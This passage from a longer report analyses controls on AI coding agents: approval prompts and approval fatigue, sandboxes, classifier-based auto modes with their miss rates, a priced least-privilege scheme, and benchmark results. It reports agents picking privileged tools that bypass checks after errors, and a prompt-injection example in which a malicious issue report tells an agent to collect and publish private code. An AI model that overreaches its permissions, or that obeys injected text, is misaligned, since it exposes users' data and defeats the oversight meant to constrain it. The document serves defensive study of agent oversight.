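If the clerk caught only 13.6% of leaks, L2 would not be the best level, whatever a leak cost. At €5,000 per leak, its net benefit would fall from €2,500 to €840, below that of both L1 and L3. A clerk who has the invoice record next to the draft should do better than a tester reading shell commands, and the company could measure the clerk's catch rate by adding deliberately faulty drafts to the queue.

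Many people also switch approvals off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 43% of active command-line users have a standing rule that lets the agent run any script in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as approving every command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. Resilient Cyber reports that, in that study, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, but fatigue would produce the same pattern.

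### Sandboxes and risk-based approval

A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests because a command that cannot affect anything outside it needs no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandboxing features that the company added to Claude Code in October 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic now argues that permission prompts are not enough by themselves and that safety depends on fixed limits on files, network access and programs.

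Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic writes that each new capability needs configuring, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. It also warns in its documentation that the sandbox for shell commands does not cover Claude Code's built-in file tools or MCP servers, which run directly on the user's machine.

**Asking only about risky actions.** Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to decide which calls to block:

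1. File reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check.
2. For most other calls, including shell commands, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking.
3. If it flags a call, it reconsiders the same information and reasons about it before deciding.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over.

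The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Injected text in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence whether it allows a call.

The two-stage check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, or about two calls in a run of 500. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The quick decision alone missed only 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of calls, or more than 40 in a run of 500. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

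In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

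Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The result shows little about how much protection auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he had predicted a disaster for coding-agent security in 2026.

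The company behind the code editor Cursor has a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Previously, some business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The developers give no miss rate, so the figures are evidence of less friction but don't measure how much protection remains. During testing, the classifier sometimes allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, which the developers treated as a sign that the policy was unclear.

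### Authority that grows during a task

Risk-based approval assesses one action at a time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026) proposes also considering the authority an agent already holds and how long it holds it. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits its owner has set. A ceiling rules out dangerous combinations altogether. The paper's example of a ceiling is Meta's Rule of Two, under which no session may combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to make changes or send something outside.

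A program called the issuer, which runs outside the model, lends the permissions and charges for every minute the agent holds them. Three things raise the price:

- **Power.** Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9.
- **Closeness to the ceiling.** If the session already has a share φ of a forbidden combination, the issuer multiplies the price by s = 1/(1 − φ). For a combination of three properties, *s* is 1.5 with one of them and 3 with two. The issuer refuses the third at any price.
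- **Repetition.** Each permission has a factor *k*, which starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently, including refused ones.

The price per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (k × w)

where *w* is the power of each borrowed permission. The agent pays from a budget, which holds up to 600 units in the example and refills at 5 units a minute. A read permission lasts at most 60 minutes and a write permission 20. The agent can return a permission early to save money, and when the budget reaches zero the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. If the budget cannot support a request that the envelope and ceiling permit, the owner decides.

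Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing build in a public project. The session already includes untrusted input, because the agent's baseline lets it read problem reports from the public. Borrowing read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute, so six minutes of diagnosis cost 9. When the agent then asks for write access, *s* rises to 3 because a public project is also an outside channel. The earlier request raises *k* for the new permission to about 1.22, so the price of both permissions is

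3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units a minute

Six minutes of repairs used about 84 units, bringing the total to 93. If the agent had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240. An agent that tries to save its budget therefore has a reason to ask for less and return it sooner.

In another example, a malicious problem report contains instructions for the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one more private project each minute. By the eighth, the charge against its budget has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget cannot support a ninth. The owner receives a single request covering 22 private projects, although the task was only to summarise problem reports. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions.

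The agent never publishes the code, because the ceiling blocks any outside channel once the session contains both untrusted input and private data. The block remains after the agent loses access to the private projects, since the model may still have their contents in its history. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long.

The proposal includes a proof that the authority an agent borrows over any period, measured as power multiplied by minutes, cannot exceed the starting budget plus whatever the issuer adds. In an hour that begins with a full budget of 600 and adds 5 per minute, an agent can hold at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900, equivalent to 15 read permissions for the whole hour, unless the owner approves more. This limits exposure but not necessarily damage, because an agent can copy a secret in seconds. The bound fails if the agent can use a credential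 that the issuer does not control.

A hijacked agent could deliberately use up the budget and stop legitimate work. The ceiling would be a bigger obstacle for the supplier agent because it would block even routine replies, like the four-state machine. The proposal suggests having the owner approve each use in such cases, which would return the agent to L2.

The worked examples come from a short simulation whose parameters were chosen to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how real agents would behave. The proposal depends on models responding to the prices they are shown. Its evidence that models currently use too much authority comes from the test with 544 scenarios.

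### The 544 scenarios

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built the test, ToolPrivBench, for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard tools and three have more privilege than the task needs. For example, an agent that has to change one employee's manager can use the ordinary personnel system or bypass its checks by writing directly to the employee database. The agent has five turns, and its first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error.

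The researchers counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all the standard ones. Six models had rates above 30%, the highest being 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors prompted much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 after one standard tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The 30% figure therefore describes agents whose standard tools have just failed, not the rate in normal work. The tools were simulated, so the test did not measure actual damage.

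Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of unnecessary privilege. One small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% after this training, but its use of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessary privilege to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities.

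The researchers behind the elastic proposal then used the same scenarios to test whether agents respond to information about privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* covers eight models. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, the agent received an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry a failed tool before escalating. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the largest gain in tasks finished without a high-privilege tool:

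| What the agent received | Used a high-privilege tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished the task | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the agent mostly tried every standard tool once and then used a high-privilege tool. Yang and colleagues' measure does not count this as excessive, although any standard tool would have worked on a second attempt. Labels that gave response times instead of privilege did not reduce early use of high-privilege tools on any model, so the content of the label mattered.

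The effect on task completion varied by model. With both the labels and the instruction, completion fell by about five percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, rose by 15 points for DeepSeek-v3.2, and fell from 82.0% to 53.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used unnecessary privilege, but without labels or the instruction it finished only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Adding the instruction raised Sonnet's completion rate to 32.0%, probably because the instruction told the agent to retry.

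These results support telling agents about privilege, but not the whole elastic proposal. The labels showed fixed costs, which agents could ignore without running out of budget, whereas the proposal's prices change with the authority an agent already holds.

### Completion losses under gates and labels

Enforced limits can also prevent useful work. The table collects results for the gates and label systems described earlier.

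| System | Test | Tasks completed without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (gate) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | About the same | About the same |
| Progent adapted for a shell (gate) | INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 17% |
| AgentSpec (gate) | Safe tasks for a household robot | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| CaMeL (labels) | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| FIDES (labels) | AgentThreatBench, three models | 83–98% | 24–74% |
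| FLOWSEAL (labels) | Harmless tasks | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| APPA (labels) | AgentThreatBench, three models | 83–98% | 64–77% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests and models differ. The comparisons within rows differ too. CaMeL's higher figure is for CaMeL without its policy checks, and FLOWSEAL's higher figure is for the best alternative defence. APPA's developers wrote the policies for FIDES.

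These losses still allow a rough estimate of costs for the supplier agent. At L3, a gate that lost 7% of tasks, roughly AgentSpec's relative loss, would cost €280 a month. If it stopped 80% of leaks, it would pay for itself once a leak cost more than €700. A label system that lost 44% of tasks, as CaMeL's checks did with GPT-5.2, would cost about €1,750 a month, more than the €1,000 the company would spend on a clerk who caught the same share of leaks. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, however, the label system could be worth the extra cost.

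### Whether limits discourage or enable the use of agents

Tines' *What is an AI harness?* argues against tight limits on the grounds that an agent that needs approval for every action becomes a slow rules engine. Tines sells software for running agents and gives no measurements. But the 97% approval rate, the experiment with testers and the number of people who skip prompts support the narrower claim that frequent approval requests protect less than they seem to. The losses under CaMeL and the adapted Progent show that automatic limits can also stop a large share of useful work.

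Tines also argues for limits, saying that successful teams made autonomy safe before granting it. Like Zeltser, it would require approval mainly for actions that are hard to reverse, which would leave people with fewer requests to review. Some of Anthropic's customers use agents more widely under such limits. The robotics company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and engineers review the finished code in the morning. Anthropic says that among its business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes than others. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because more productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it.

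Both sides can cite the 25% figure. Auto mode removes most approval requests, which supports the view that those requests hold agents back. But it replaces them with another limit, and without one, many companies might not let an agent run overnight at all. A fair test would randomly assign developers to manual approval, auto mode or no checks, then compare the work they finish and the harm their agents do.

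The claim that strict limits push staff towards unapproved agents has weaker support. Anthropic says engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, were bypassing permission checks out of fatigue, but inside an approved product. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that unknown agents are common, but did not show whether strict limits were the reason. A company could find out by tightening the limits for some teams and comparing how many unapproved agents turn up on those teams and on the others.
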